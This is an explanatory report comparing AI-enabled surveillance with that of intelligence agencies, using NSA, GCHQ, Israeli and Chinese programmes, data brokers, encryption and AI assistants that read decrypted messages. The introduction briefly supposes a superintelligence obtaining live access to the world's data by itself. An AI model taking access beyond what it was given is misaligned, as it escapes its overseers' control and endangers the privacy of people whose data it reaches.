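# AI Surveillance Compared with Intelligence Agencies, and What a Superintelligence Linked to Global Data Could Do

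## The two questions and the terms they need

Intelligence agencies are government bodies that gather information, much of it secretly, about foreign states, armed groups and individuals. Some, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, specialise in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals. They tap cables, require companies to hand over messages, and store the results in databases that analysts search. They collect far more than their staff can read, which limited the agencies for decades because only a person could follow a conversation.

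Large language models have changed that last part. A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, summarise and translate documents and answer questions about them. Anyone can rent one. This raises two questions. The first is whether having advanced AI gives a person, company or government surveillance power comparable to an intelligence agency's. The second is what a superintelligence (roughly, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) could do beyond that if it had live access to the world's data.

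People who build these systems worry about this too. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the risks of advanced AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he counts AI-powered mass surveillance among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he fears such power in the hands of governments, above all China's, and also of AI companies, which he admitted was awkward to write as the head of one. Checking his warning requires a comparison, and "surveillance power" has too many distinct parts to compare as a whole.

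### Six stages

It helps to follow a piece of information from the cable or phone where it starts to the decision where it ends up.

| Stage | What the holder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gets to a place where data passes or sits | A phone company lets an agency attach equipment to a fibre-optic cable. |
| Collection | Stores some or all of that data | A filter on the cable keeps every email to or from one address and drops the rest. |
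| Reading | Works out what the stored material means | An analyst listens to a forty-minute call and notes who promised to send money. |
| Linking | Joins separate records to one person or group | Starting from one phone number, a program lists everyone who called it, then everyone who called them. |
| Prediction | Estimates what someone will do, or who is dangerous | Software scores visa applicants on how likely they are to overstay. |
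| Action | Uses the result on somebody | Border officers turn a traveller back. |

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written by a committee of outside experts at the request of the US intelligence leadership, describes a similar model. An agency extracts data from a signal, filters it, stores it, analyses it and passes on the findings. The first three steps make up collection. The model excludes access, meaning how an agency gets to the signal, and action, meaning what happens after the findings reach other analysts or a policy maker. It also groups reading, linking and prediction together as "analysis". That was reasonable in 2015, but they need to be separate here because AI may be very good at one of them and poor at another.

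"Comparable" has to mean comparable at a given stage, because agencies and AI systems have different strengths. An agency has legal powers, cable taps and field officers, while a language model on its own can work only on the data somebody gives it. But a company with enough chips can start ten thousand more copies of a model in an afternoon, and an agency cannot hire and vet ten thousand more linguists in a month. Averaging the stages into one score would be misleading because they depend on each other. Even an excellent analyst produces nothing without data, and an agency with a huge store of data can use only what its analysts have time to read.

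Intelligence agencies also use AI, which complicates the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, quotes a 2024 statement in which the then heads of the CIA and MI6 described using AI for work ranging "from summarisation to ideation". The strongest holder may be an agency that has bought the AI.

### Terms for what agencies do

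Bulk collection means gathering a whole stream or dataset without first naming a target. Targeted collection means gathering the communications of named persons or accounts. It requires a selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number that picks communications out of a stream or database. In an example from the National Research Council, officers arrest a terrorist and find the address hardcase45@example.com on his phone. Saving only the mail to and from that address is targeted collection, while saving the mail of everyone with an AOL account would be bulk collection.

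The line between those two cases is blurry, and official definitions don't help much. President Biden's October 2022 order on signals intelligence (text on GovInfo) defines bulk collection as acquiring large quantities of data "without the use of discriminants", meaning terms that narrow what a filter keeps. A 2014 presidential directive had used nearly the same wording, and the National Research Council had pointed out problems with it before Biden's order. Under this definition, collection filtered by the term "Syria" counts as targeted even though it sweeps in vast numbers of people of no interest, while unfiltered collection from a line that carries only one man's traffic counts as bulk. The Council's committee preferred to call collection bulk if a significant share of the stored data has nothing to do with current targets. It conceded that "significant" is also vague and that bulk and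 targeted collection lie on a continuum.

Section 702 is the US law that let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, with the help of US companies, until Congress let it expire on 12 June 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The law never allowed bulk collection, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The report also lists 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. These statements are consistent, because an official assurance that collection is "targeted" describes how an agency chooses whom to collect on and doesn't limit how many it chooses. The figure is not a count of people, since ODNI also counts a group or a foreign power as one target.

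People who are not targets also end up in the database through incidental collection, which is the capture of their communications because they were in contact with a target. American debate uses the term more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* applies it to Americans' communications that the government picks up while targeting foreigners. But a Belgian dentist who emails a target is in the same position, with fewer legal protections.

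Metadata is data about a communication (who, when, where, how long), and content is what the people in it said or wrote. For a phone call, metadata normally covers the two numbers, the time and the duration. For an email, it covers the addresses and the time of sending, while the subject line counts as content. Metadata alone can still reveal a lot. The National Research Council gives a made-up table of call records that includes a three-minute call at 10:10 p.m. A phone directory shows that the number called belongs to a pizza shop, so the caller was probably ordering a pizza.

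Intelligence agencies do not all define even "collection" the same way. The committee treats data as collected once the government stores it for more than a few hours, and the NSA's definition differs in some respects. Differences over terms have had consequences. Some NSA analysts searched a database of Americans' phone records for several years without the proper authority, because the NSA and the court that supervises it understood the word "archive" differently.

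Collecting a message is also different from reading it. CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the contents of a stored Section 702 message and the people who took part in it stay unknown until someone runs a query that retrieves it. The National Research Council reports that queries are often so narrow that very little of a bulk collection is ever examined. Defenders of these programmes can take some comfort from that, but partly because the capacity to read messages is limited. A machine that could read the whole store would weaken that comfort unless the rules on queries stayed in force.

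### Terms for what AI does

Language models process text and images in units called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so an hour of talk at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. Companies charge for their models by the token, so one can calculate what it would cost to have a model read a given set of messages.

Triage is a low-effort first pass over material to decide what gets closer reading. A small model might discard spam and messages about dinner plans, a larger one might read what remains, and a person might see only the last few items. The National Research Council describes analysts using the word more narrowly, to mean sorting a list of phone numbers or addresses by how urgent a threat the people behind them pose.

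The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His 2014 book on the subject shaped much of the later debate. IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* explains that "virtually all" excludes systems that beat people only at a bounded set of tasks. A chess program does not qualify, nor would a program that translated intercepted calls perfectly but did nothing else.

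Bostrom's definition covers how well a system thinks but doesn't specify what data it can access. A superintelligence on a computer with no network connection would have no surveillance power. Live access to the world's data is a separate assumption, and either someone would have to arrange it or the system would have to get it itself. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a system, so claims about what one could do with the data have to rest on argument and on known limits, such as what the data contains.

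### Schneier's hypothesis

In December 2023 the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished spying from surveillance in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. In his example, a private detective hired to spy on someone bugs their house, taps their phone and reports what they said. A detective hired to put the same person under surveillance reports where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought.

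Surveillance in this sense used to be expensive because someone had to follow the person being watched. Then phones began recording where people were, credit cards began recording what they bought, and companies found it cheap to keep all the data. Phone taps have long captured conversations, and modern spyware can break into a smartphone, but a person still has to sort through what was said. Governments can censor posts that contain certain words, but Schneier calls this method coarse and easy to get around. He argues that the need for human labour has limited spying.

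He thinks AI is about to remove that limit. A model can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. Watchers can already use location records to find pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting. With AI to read conversations, they could also find out who has discussed a given subject in the past month. They could map an organisation from the inside by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then tracing whom those people pass the instructions to.

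In terms of the six stages, Schneier's "surveillance" is mostly the collection and linking of metadata, and his "spying" is mostly the reading of content. From here on, this report uses "surveillance" in its ordinary sense, which covers both. In *AI and Spying*, a later revision of the essay for a law journal, Schneier (2026) writes that the need for labour has always limited "mass spying", where the earlier text had just "spying". The extra word improves the claim, because any police force had enough staff to listen to one suspect, but none had enough to listen to everyone.

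Neither version estimates how much material there is, what reading it would cost or how often the machine would get it wrong. Schneier admits that the tools miss important things and that some are still primitive, but he replies that humans miss things too, and that AI tools keep improving and can be copied by the million. This is a plausible argument about where the tools are heading, but it leaves open how capable they are now.

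His claim that human labour limited mass spying, and that AI removes that limit, is best treated as a hypothesis to test from here on. It could be wrong for several reasons. Labour may not have been the tightest limit. The National Research Council says agencies narrow their attention at every step mainly to make the most of limited resources and to obey the rules, and cheap machine reading does not remove the rules. Encryption could leave AI with little to read. Reading everything might still cost too much, or AI might make so many errors that people have to check most of its output. Even if AI could read everything, it might miss the few people who matter.

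### What the public record cannot show

Testing any of this requires knowing what agencies can do now, and most of that is secret. The best-documented data volumes come from the NSA papers that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, so they are thirteen years old. The National Research Council's committee, working at the government's request, received unclassified examples of how analysts use bulk data in three categories, but officials told it the set was incomplete.

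Official statistics have improved since then, but they are still incomplete. ODNI counts court orders, targets, searches for Americans' data and the Americans' names that agencies reveal to one another, but it does not report how many messages the agencies store. Most of its figures concern the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute that contained Section 702. ODNI's report has no section on collection under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most US intelligence collection abroad, including bulk collection. The number of Section 702 targets rose by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. ODNI attributes such changes to factors such as world events and new technology, but says it often cannot give details without revealing sensitive information.

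Incidental collection is a worse gap because there may be no number to leak. Fortune (2023), covering a report by the US government's privacy watchdog, wrote that the Section 702 programmes constantly pick up Americans' communications and that no agency keeps data on this. Restore the Fourth's *The NSA promised a public estimate of Section 702 surveillance* says that members of Congress and civil society groups have been asking for an estimate for over a decade and still don't have one.

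There is even less evidence about how the agencies use AI. Privacy International based its account on leaked documents, cryptic procurement notices and public statements. It says that agencies "appear to" use AI to make sense of large quantities of data, and that the tools can "likely" map relationships and track movement. AI companies, by contrast, publish prices and test scores every few weeks. Any comparison from open sources therefore compares the commercial AI of 2026 with what was known about the agencies in 2013, plus whatever has come out since. That probably makes the agencies look weaker at reading than they are, since they can buy the same models as everyone else. The comparison could either overstate or understate their access, because they may have found new sources since 2013 and may also have lost some old ones to encryption.

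## How much intelligence agencies collect

Public figures on collection come in units that cannot be converted into one another. American officials count targets. The documents Snowden leaked give figures in records, "telephone events" and terabytes, while newspapers often give the population of the country concerned. The same system can look enormous in one unit and modest in another, so the first thing to check about any figure is its unit.

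### Targets and searches under Section 702

The newest official figures are for Section 702. The law lapsed in June, but collection under it continues for now, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026). ODNI estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The number has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020, probably because of the pandemic.

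Suppose the NSA collects on one phone number and two email addresses. If it knows that all three belong to the same man, ODNI counts one target. If it doesn't, ODNI counts three. ODNI prefers this method because it reduces the risk of understating how many people the government targets. But ODNI also counts a whole group as one target, which can understate the number of people, so the number targeted could be above or below ODNI's count of 349,823.

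The number of targets is a poor guide to the number of messages collected, because some people use email far more than others. If every target in 2025 sent and received five messages a day, the government would have collected about 1.7 million messages daily. At fifty a day, it would have collected about 17 million, or more than six billion over the year. Both rates are hypothetical, and ODNI publishes nothing that would let an outsider choose between them. The target count also excludes people whose messages were collected incidentally.

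ODNI also publishes how often agencies search the stored material for Americans:

| Who searched | What ODNI counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | Search terms for Americans, used on content | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA | Searches for Americans in metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| FBI (years run from December to November) | Search terms for Americans, used on content or metadata | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

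These rows shouldn't be added together because they count different things. An email address that analysts search for forty times counts once in the first row but forty times in the second. The NSA also includes in the first row addresses that its lawyers approved for searches but nobody ever used. The FBI counts search terms, but it often runs them in batches, and if one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, it counts all fifty. It also searches a much smaller store of data than the NSA does, because it receives material on only about 3% of the targets, roughly 10,600 in 2025.

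The table covers only searches for Americans. ODNI gives no total for searches about foreigners, the programme's intended targets. A single search may return nothing or thousands of messages, so these counts are a poor guide to how much anyone reads.

Another of ODNI's statistics is easy to misread, because a single report can raise it sharply without any change in policy. Intelligence reports normally hide Americans' names, but other agencies can ask the NSA to reveal them. The NSA revealed 12,873 identities in response to such requests in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

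### Bulk collection and the Bahamas

There is no equivalent of the Section 702 target count for Executive Order 12333, and bulk collection under the order is not aimed at specific targets. According to Just Security, the order allows bulk collection "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations". Agencies have used it to collect all the calls into and out of a country, or all the data passing through a foreign data centre.

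In *The National Security Agency* (2013), a statement released two months after the first Snowden stories, the NSA describes its method in more targeted terms. It starts with a foreign person or organisation of interest, works out whom they talk to and how, finds the equipment that carries those communications, looks for weaknesses in it, and fits its collection to those weaknesses. The NSA acknowledges that this often involves collecting metadata to find out where the useful communications are. The two accounts are compatible, because an agency can start with one target, such as a smuggler, and decide that the easiest way to intercept his communications is to record everyone's.

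Just Security considers it "almost certain" that collection under the order dwarfs collection under Section 702. Nobody has published a total for either, so this is an inference from the rules, but it is a good one because the few bulk programmes that have leaked are so large. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology list several of them in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to the 2013 and 2014 news reports they cite, the NSA collected nearly 5 billion mobile phone location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day. It also intercepted data from Google and Yahoo accounts as the data travelled between the companies' foreign data centres.

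The best-documented case is SOMALGET, an NSA system that recorded the audio of virtually every mobile call made in, to or from the Bahamas and kept it for up to a month. The Intercept's *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* described how it worked, using documents from Snowden. Police in many countries tap suspects' calls through equipment on the phone network, which private contractors often install and maintain. The US Drug Enforcement Administration asks foreign governments for such taps in drug cases. The NSA appears to have used this arrangement as cover to connect to the part of the network that carries calls between the phone masts and the central exchanges. ABC News' *Ah, Bahamas* (2014) reported that the Bahamian government knew nothing about it.

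In a 2012 memo, an NSA official explained that SOMALGET lets analysts listen to calls made before they became interested in a phone number. Metadata alone would show whom the number called, but analysts would have to guess what was said. Ordinary wiretaps record only calls made after someone has picked the target. The Intercept reported that one of the NSA's success stories was finding a person who arranged marijuana shipments through the US mail. That is a minor result for a system that recorded a whole country's calls, but another document describes the Bahamas as a "test bed", and a small, friendly country is a sensible place to test such a system.

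An NSA glossary published in 2014 puts SOMALGET at over 100 million "call events" a day. SOMALGET ran in the Bahamas and in a second country, which The Intercept declined to name for fear of causing violence. The second country probably produced most of the traffic, because the Bahamas had fewer than 400,000 residents and would have needed at least 250 events per resident a day to reach that total alone. The glossary doesn't define a call event, and one call might generate several.

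Storing the Bahamian calls would have been easy. Speech on a standard mobile network of that period took up about 13 kilobits a second, or roughly 6 megabytes an hour. If each resident spent ten minutes a day on the phone, a month of the country's calls would come to around 12 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive today. Getting access to the network and finding people with time to listen were harder.

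SOMALGET was part of a larger NSA programme, MYSTIC, which collected mobile phone metadata in five countries with a combined population of more than 250 million. The NSA recorded audio in only two of those countries, and the population figure includes babies and people without phones, so it is not a count of people whose calls were recorded. The NSA refused to comment on the programme to The Intercept, except to deny that its foreign collection is arbitrary and unconstrained.

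### Tempora and XKEYSCORE

GCHQ's Tempora took data directly from fibre-optic cables. The Guardian (2013) reported that by 2012 GCHQ was handling 600 million telephone events a day, had tapped more than 200 cables and could process data from at least 46 of them at a time. Kelly's *British Spy Agency ‘Masters the Internet’* says GCHQ could keep stored data for up to 30 days. The Hindu's *U.K. system churns out more ‘metadata than NSA’*, which carried the Guardian's text, adds that 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 from the NSA were assigned to sift the data. That is more than a million telephone events per analyst per day, not counting emails.

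News coverage often quotes a bigger number for Tempora, 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a day. This is what 200 cables could carry if each ran at its full 10 gigabits a second around the clock, and the Guardian qualified the figure with "in theory". GCHQ could process data from about 46 cables at a time, which would deliver about 5 petabytes a day at full speed. Real cables also have spare capacity, so the true intake was probably lower still, unless GCHQ could process many more than 46 cables.

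The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) said that about 100,000 "bearers", the channels inside fibre-optic cables, carry the vast majority of internet communications, and that GCHQ could theoretically access only a small percentage of them. The committee said in its press release that GCHQ's systems operate on a very small percentage of the bearers and collect only a fraction of what those carry.

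Both accounts could be accurate. Ten gigabits a second is a plausible speed for one bearer but low for a whole undersea cable, so the "cables" in the leaked papers may have been bearers. If so, 200 would be 0.2% of the total, and 46 would be about 0.05%. GCHQ could have been storing petabytes every day while tapping less than 1% of the internet's bearers.

The committee took the small share as evidence that GCHQ wasn't conducting blanket interception. At the time, Just Security called this one of the most problematic parts of the report. The committee was right that GCHQ wasn't collecting everything, but agencies choose their channels, and a channel between a war zone and a European capital is more useful to them than one full of films. The results suggest that GCHQ chose well. According to *Scale of use*, part of a British review of bulk powers, just under half of all GCHQ intelligence reporting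 drew on data from bulk interception, as did more than half of its counter-terrorism reporting.

XKEYSCORE, an NSA system, let analysts search internet traffic that the agency had recently captured. The data stayed near where the NSA collected it, at roughly 150 sites around the world, and analysts could query it from their desks. The Guardian's *XKeyscore* (2013) described a search form that asked for an email address, a time period and a justification. The Register (2013) reported that the system collected at least 41 billion records in one month of 2012, or about 1.4 billion a day. The available documents don't define a record, and one person loading a few web pages could generate dozens.

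Storage limited how long the NSA could keep data. Some sites received more than 20 terabytes a day and could keep it for only 24 hours. More typically, XKEYSCORE held content for three to five days and metadata for about a month, which The Intercept (2015) confirmed from documents dated 2009. Analysts could move anything interesting to another database, Pinwale, which kept it for up to five years. So a large part of what the NSA collected disappeared within a week unless a person or a filter picked it out. Storage has become much cheaper since then, so the limits are probably longer now, but the newer ones aren't public.

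The totals for the NSA and GCHQ overlap. The Guardian reported that 850,000 NSA employees and contractors had access to GCHQ databases, and the NSA says it works with "well over 30" countries. Adding the totals for GCHQ's Tempora and the NSA's XKEYSCORE would therefore count some material twice, while counting only what the NSA collects itself would leave out what its partners share.

### The NSA's arithmetic

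The NSA has given a figure for its collection as a whole only once in the sources considered here, in that August 2013 statement. It was meant to reassure people. The NSA said that the internet carries 1,826 petabytes of information a day, a number it took from an unnamed technology company. The agency "touches" about 1.6% of that, and selects 0.025% of what it touches for review. Multiplying these out gives:

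- 1,826 petabytes × 1.6% = about 29 petabytes touched a day
- 29 petabytes × 0.025% = about 7.3 terabytes selected for review a day
- 1.6% × 0.025% = 0.0004% of the world's traffic

The NSA's published figure of 0.00004% is ten times too small. The agency also described it as less than one part in a million, but its own inputs give four parts in a million. Techdirt's *Did The NSA Think The Public Can't Do Math* (2013) mocked the error. The NSA may have dropped a digit in the answer or gotten a digit wrong in one of the inputs, and its statement doesn't show which.

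The same statement compares the world's communications to a basketball court, on which the NSA's "total collection" would take up less space than a dime. A dime covers about 0.00006% of a professional court, so the comparison matches the misprinted number. With the correct number, the material selected for review would cover about seven dimes. "Total collection" is an odd name for that material, because the data the agency touches would cover seven square metres, about the size of a small bedroom.

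Jeff Jarvis (2013), in *How much data NSA really gets*, asked whether "touches" meant that the NSA was ingesting the data, storing it or analysing it, and pointed out that the agency hadn't said. He calculated that 29 petabytes a day was 126 times what Facebook users were adding in photos. His other comparison, that the NSA was equal to "400 Googles", is much weaker because it compares different things, dividing the NSA's share of one day's traffic by the share of all online data that Google said it had indexed in 2010.

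If all 150 XKEYSCORE sites had received 20 terabytes a day, the system would have taken in 3 petabytes a day, about a tenth of what the NSA said it touched. The NSA's figure may therefore include data that a filter inspected for a fraction of a second and then discarded. This is only a guess, because some sites received more than 20 terabytes a day and the NSA had other systems.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA could reach roughly 75% of American internet traffic, and EFF, the digital rights group, argued that the official response did not deny it. This is compatible with the 1.6% figure, which covers the traffic the agency touches worldwide rather than what it could reach inside the United States. What an agency could reach may matter more for judging its power, because it can change its filters much faster than it can get access to a new cable.

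Percentages of traffic can understate how much an agency learns, because a file's size has little to do with how revealing it is. The 7.3 terabytes selected each day would be a few thousand hours of high-definition video, or more than a trillion words of plain text. The real mixture is somewhere in between, and its makeup greatly affects whether people or machines could read it.

### Israel's call archive and China's police systems

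In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian revealed that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had been storing recordings of mobile calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Sources in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". That figure is believable because it comes to only four or five calls per person per day in a population of over five million.

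The reporters found that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The hours are only a conversion from terabytes, and the data may not all have been phone calls. Even so, the archive seems to have been far larger than anything the Bahamas would have required. An agency with access to a phone network can now rent storage instead of building its own.

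A company that rents cloud services to an intelligence agency has some control over their use. Microsoft first said it had no information about the kind of data the unit was storing. After a review, it announced in September 2025 that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had switched off certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. That cut off one supplier but didn't affect the unit's access to the phone network.

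China's collection is harder to measure, and the number people usually quote is a count of cameras. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported a forecast by the research firm IHS Markit that the world would have over a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, slightly more than half of them in China. Forecasts like this include cameras in shops and apartment blocks. Police can use many of those, but that doesn't mean all half a billion cameras feed into one system. The forecast also doesn't cover how long anyone keeps the footage.

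The policing platform in Xinjiang, a region of about 25 million people in north-west China, is smaller and more worrying. The government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there. Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras and phone checks with information that officers enter by hand. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app, reverse-engineered it, and published the results in 2019. The app prompted officers to record details as minor as a person's blood type and the colour of their car, and to investigate people for using too much electricity or avoiding the front door.

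Human Rights Watch could tell from the app what information the police wanted, but not how many records the central system holds. The system may hold relatively little data, since a few pages of text on each of 25 million people would take up less than a terabyte, a fraction of what one busy XKEYSCORE site received in a day. Even so, it may give the police more control over those people than a year of unexamined phone recordings would.

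### Data that agencies buy

Governments can buy some of the most revealing data about people without intercepting anything. Brokers collect this data, known as commercially available information, from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records. They sell it to anyone, but mostly to advertisers.

According to the ACLU and CDT, the location broker X-Mode paid developers to include its code in their apps, among them a weather app, a popular Muslim prayer app and a dating app. When an app recorded its user's location, the code sent it to X-Mode, which sold it to customers including the US military. US Special Operations Command bought access to another product, Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see every tracked device inside it, and trace where else one of those devices has been.

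The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff needed only internal approval to search. Several military agencies, including the NSA, have also bought "netflow" records. These show which computers connected to each other and when, and they can reveal the websites a person visits. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service also buy from data brokers.

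The total amount of data the agencies buy is unclear. The two groups say that agencies spend millions of dollars on it, but they give no total of the people or records involved, and not all of the contracts are public. The best indication of scale is a 2025 report by 404 Media, which they cite, that ICE planned to buy a tool that tracks the locations of hundreds of millions of phones every day. The groups oppose these purchases and chose examples that support their case, but much of their evidence comes from the government's own letters and memos. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, also said that the same information would be top secret if the agencies had collected it by traditional methods.

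Bought data covers only people whose smartphones have apps that share their information, and it rarely includes what anyone said. A careful spy can avoid appearing in most of it. For everyone else, it gives any buyer, not just an intelligence agency, some of what the NSA got in 2013 by intercepting 5 billion location records a day. Agencies' biggest lead over everybody else is in collection, and the data market narrows that lead for location and browsing, though not for private conversations.

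### The figures side by side

| System and date | Population covered | Type of data | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 (2025) | 349,823 foreign targets and the people in contact with them; number of people unknown | Content and metadata | Unknown |
| SOMALGET (2013) | The Bahamas (under 400,000 residents) and an unnamed country | Audio of mobile calls, kept for up to a month in the Bahamas | Over 100 million "call events" a day |
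| MYSTIC, including SOMALGET (2013) | Five countries with over 250 million residents; number of phone users unknown | Mobile phone metadata, with audio in two countries | Total unknown |
| Tempora (2012) | Unknown | Internet and phone traffic from cables | 600 million telephone events a day; bytes stored unknown |
| XKEYSCORE (2012) | Unknown | Internet content and metadata | At least 41 billion records in a month |
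| NSA as a whole (2013) | Unknown | Internet traffic | About 29 petabytes touched and 7.3 terabytes selected a day |
| Unit 8200 archive (2025) | Gaza and the West Bank, over five million people | Audio of mobile calls | 11,500 terabytes of military data; share that is calls unknown |
| Cameras in China (forecast for 2021) | Unknown | Video | Over 500 million cameras; footage kept unknown |
| Xinjiang policing platform (2019) | A region of about 25 million people | Identity, movement, phone and household records | Unknown |
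| US purchases from brokers (to 2025) | Unknown; one tool tracks hundreds of millions of phones | Location and browsing records | Unknown |

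## Encryption, AI assistants and the data that companies hold

The NSA needed equipment on the phone network to record calls in the Bahamas. GCHQ needed access to cables, and ICE needed a broker willing to sell it data. A language model doesn't provide this kind of access on its own, unless it breaks into other people's computers.

Some AI companies are better placed for surveillance because they also offer email services, phones and chatbots, through which huge numbers of people give them data every day. The NSA was using companies like these as a source long before chatbots existed.

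### PRISM and the spread of encryption

In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post revealed PRISM, the NSA programme that collects data from American internet companies under Section 702. An analyst picks a selector, such as the Gmail address of a foreigner abroad. The government sends it to Google, and Google has to hand over that account's messages. NSA slides listed nine providers, including Microsoft, Facebook, Skype and Apple. The newspapers first reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and according to later official accounts, they send data in response to legal orders.

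According to a 2011 opinion from the court that supervises the NSA, the agency was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, and about 91% came from internet companies rather than from cables. ODNI counted 89,138 targets in 2013. If there were about as many in 2011, the NSA was getting roughly eight communications per target per day.

Companies encrypted much more of their traffic after 2013. Ordinary web encryption scrambles a message between the user's device and the company's server. Someone tapping the cable can't read the message, but the company can, so PRISM still works. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys on the devices of the people talking, so the company can't read the messages it passes along or provide readable copies in response to a legal order.

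End-to-end encryption is older than the Snowden leaks. According to the applied cryptography blog Cryptography Engineering, the first widely deployed service to use it was Apple's iMessage, in 2011. Its use grew most in 2016, when WhatsApp turned it on for about a billion users. That year, the US government fought Apple in court to get past the encryption on an alleged terrorist's iPhone. The FBI now recommends end-to-end encrypted services.

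The encryption itself seems sound. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"* (2026) quotes an announcement from researchers who used AI agents to write a proof that the protocol behind the messaging app Signal meets its security goals. The proof is over six million lines long and written in a language that a computer can check. The agents flagged about 1% of it for human review. The proof doesn't cover the phone that the protocol runs on.

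Encryption also leaves metadata exposed, because a service has to know where to deliver a message. How much an agency can get depends on what the service records. According to a January 2021 FBI guide obtained by the transparency group Property of the People, WhatsApp could report the sender and recipient of a target's messages every 15 minutes, while Signal could give only the dates when someone registered and last connected. Ordinary email is usually not end-to-end encrypted, so a PRISM order for a Gmail account still gets the contents.

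Encrypted messages can also be read on the phones at either end. iPhones kept copies of notifications, including the message text, after the messages themselves had disappeared. Police used forensic tools to recover Signal messages from these copies, according to the privacy newsletter Techlore, until Apple fixed the problem in an update. They needed physical access to each phone, so the method was no use for watching a whole population.

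### Assistants that read the screen

AI assistants could make endpoints useful for surveillance on a much larger scale. Over the past year, Google and Apple have both released AI features in their operating systems that can read the contents of apps, as Klosowski noted in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026), an article for EFF. For example, an assistant asked to add a dinner invitation to the calendar has to read the invitation, which the phone has already decrypted.

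Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, can access this material by searching an index of the content in the user's apps. Engadget's *Siri can index more of your personal data* explains that the index covers Apple's own apps by default, including Messages and Notes, and other apps whose developers support it. Siri can also read the screen, so even if a developer keeps a messaging app out of the index, Siri could still read messages when the user displays them.

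Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, argues that an assistant that reads messages before encryption or after decryption makes the encryption irrelevant to privacy, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. "Irrelevant" is slightly too strong, since encryption still prevents anyone who taps the cable from reading the messages. But if the assistant sends the text to a server, a company may again hold text that end-to-end encryption was meant to keep from it.

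On 20 November 2026, Signal announced that it would start blocking AI assistants from reading messages in its app. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026) describes how the blocking works. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots inside the app by default, so Siri can't capture the messages. On many Android phones, Signal can't reliably detect screenshot attempts, so it waits until an assistant tries to read the screen and then turns the protection on. The reviewer who tried to take a screenshot got an image of the Signal logo on a white background.

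Signal had already used a similar trick on Windows, where Microsoft's Recall feature takes screenshots every few seconds and saves them in a searchable database on the computer. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, explains that the app now marks its window with the copy-protection flag that blocks screenshots of films. jlund called this the best choice available, since Microsoft had given developers no proper way to opt out, and also warned that running an AI model locally doesn't make it safe, because it could still build a profile of the user for advertisers.

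The new protection has large gaps. Signal told users that an assistant could still find messages in files stored on the device, and TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* quotes Whittaker as admitting, "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS." Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* reports that if one person in a chat turns the protection off, an assistant on that person's phone can read both sides of the conversation, whatever the other person's settings.

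The risk that someone's assistant will send a chat to a company grows with the size of the group. Suppose one person in five uses an assistant that sends message text to a company. If people choose their assistants independently, a chat between two people has a 36% chance of including at least one such user, and a group chat of ten has an 89% chance. An assistant won't read every chat on a phone, but many of the messages of a person who avoids AI entirely could still end up on an AI company's servers. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* raises the same problem, and adds that people could always share what their friends told them.

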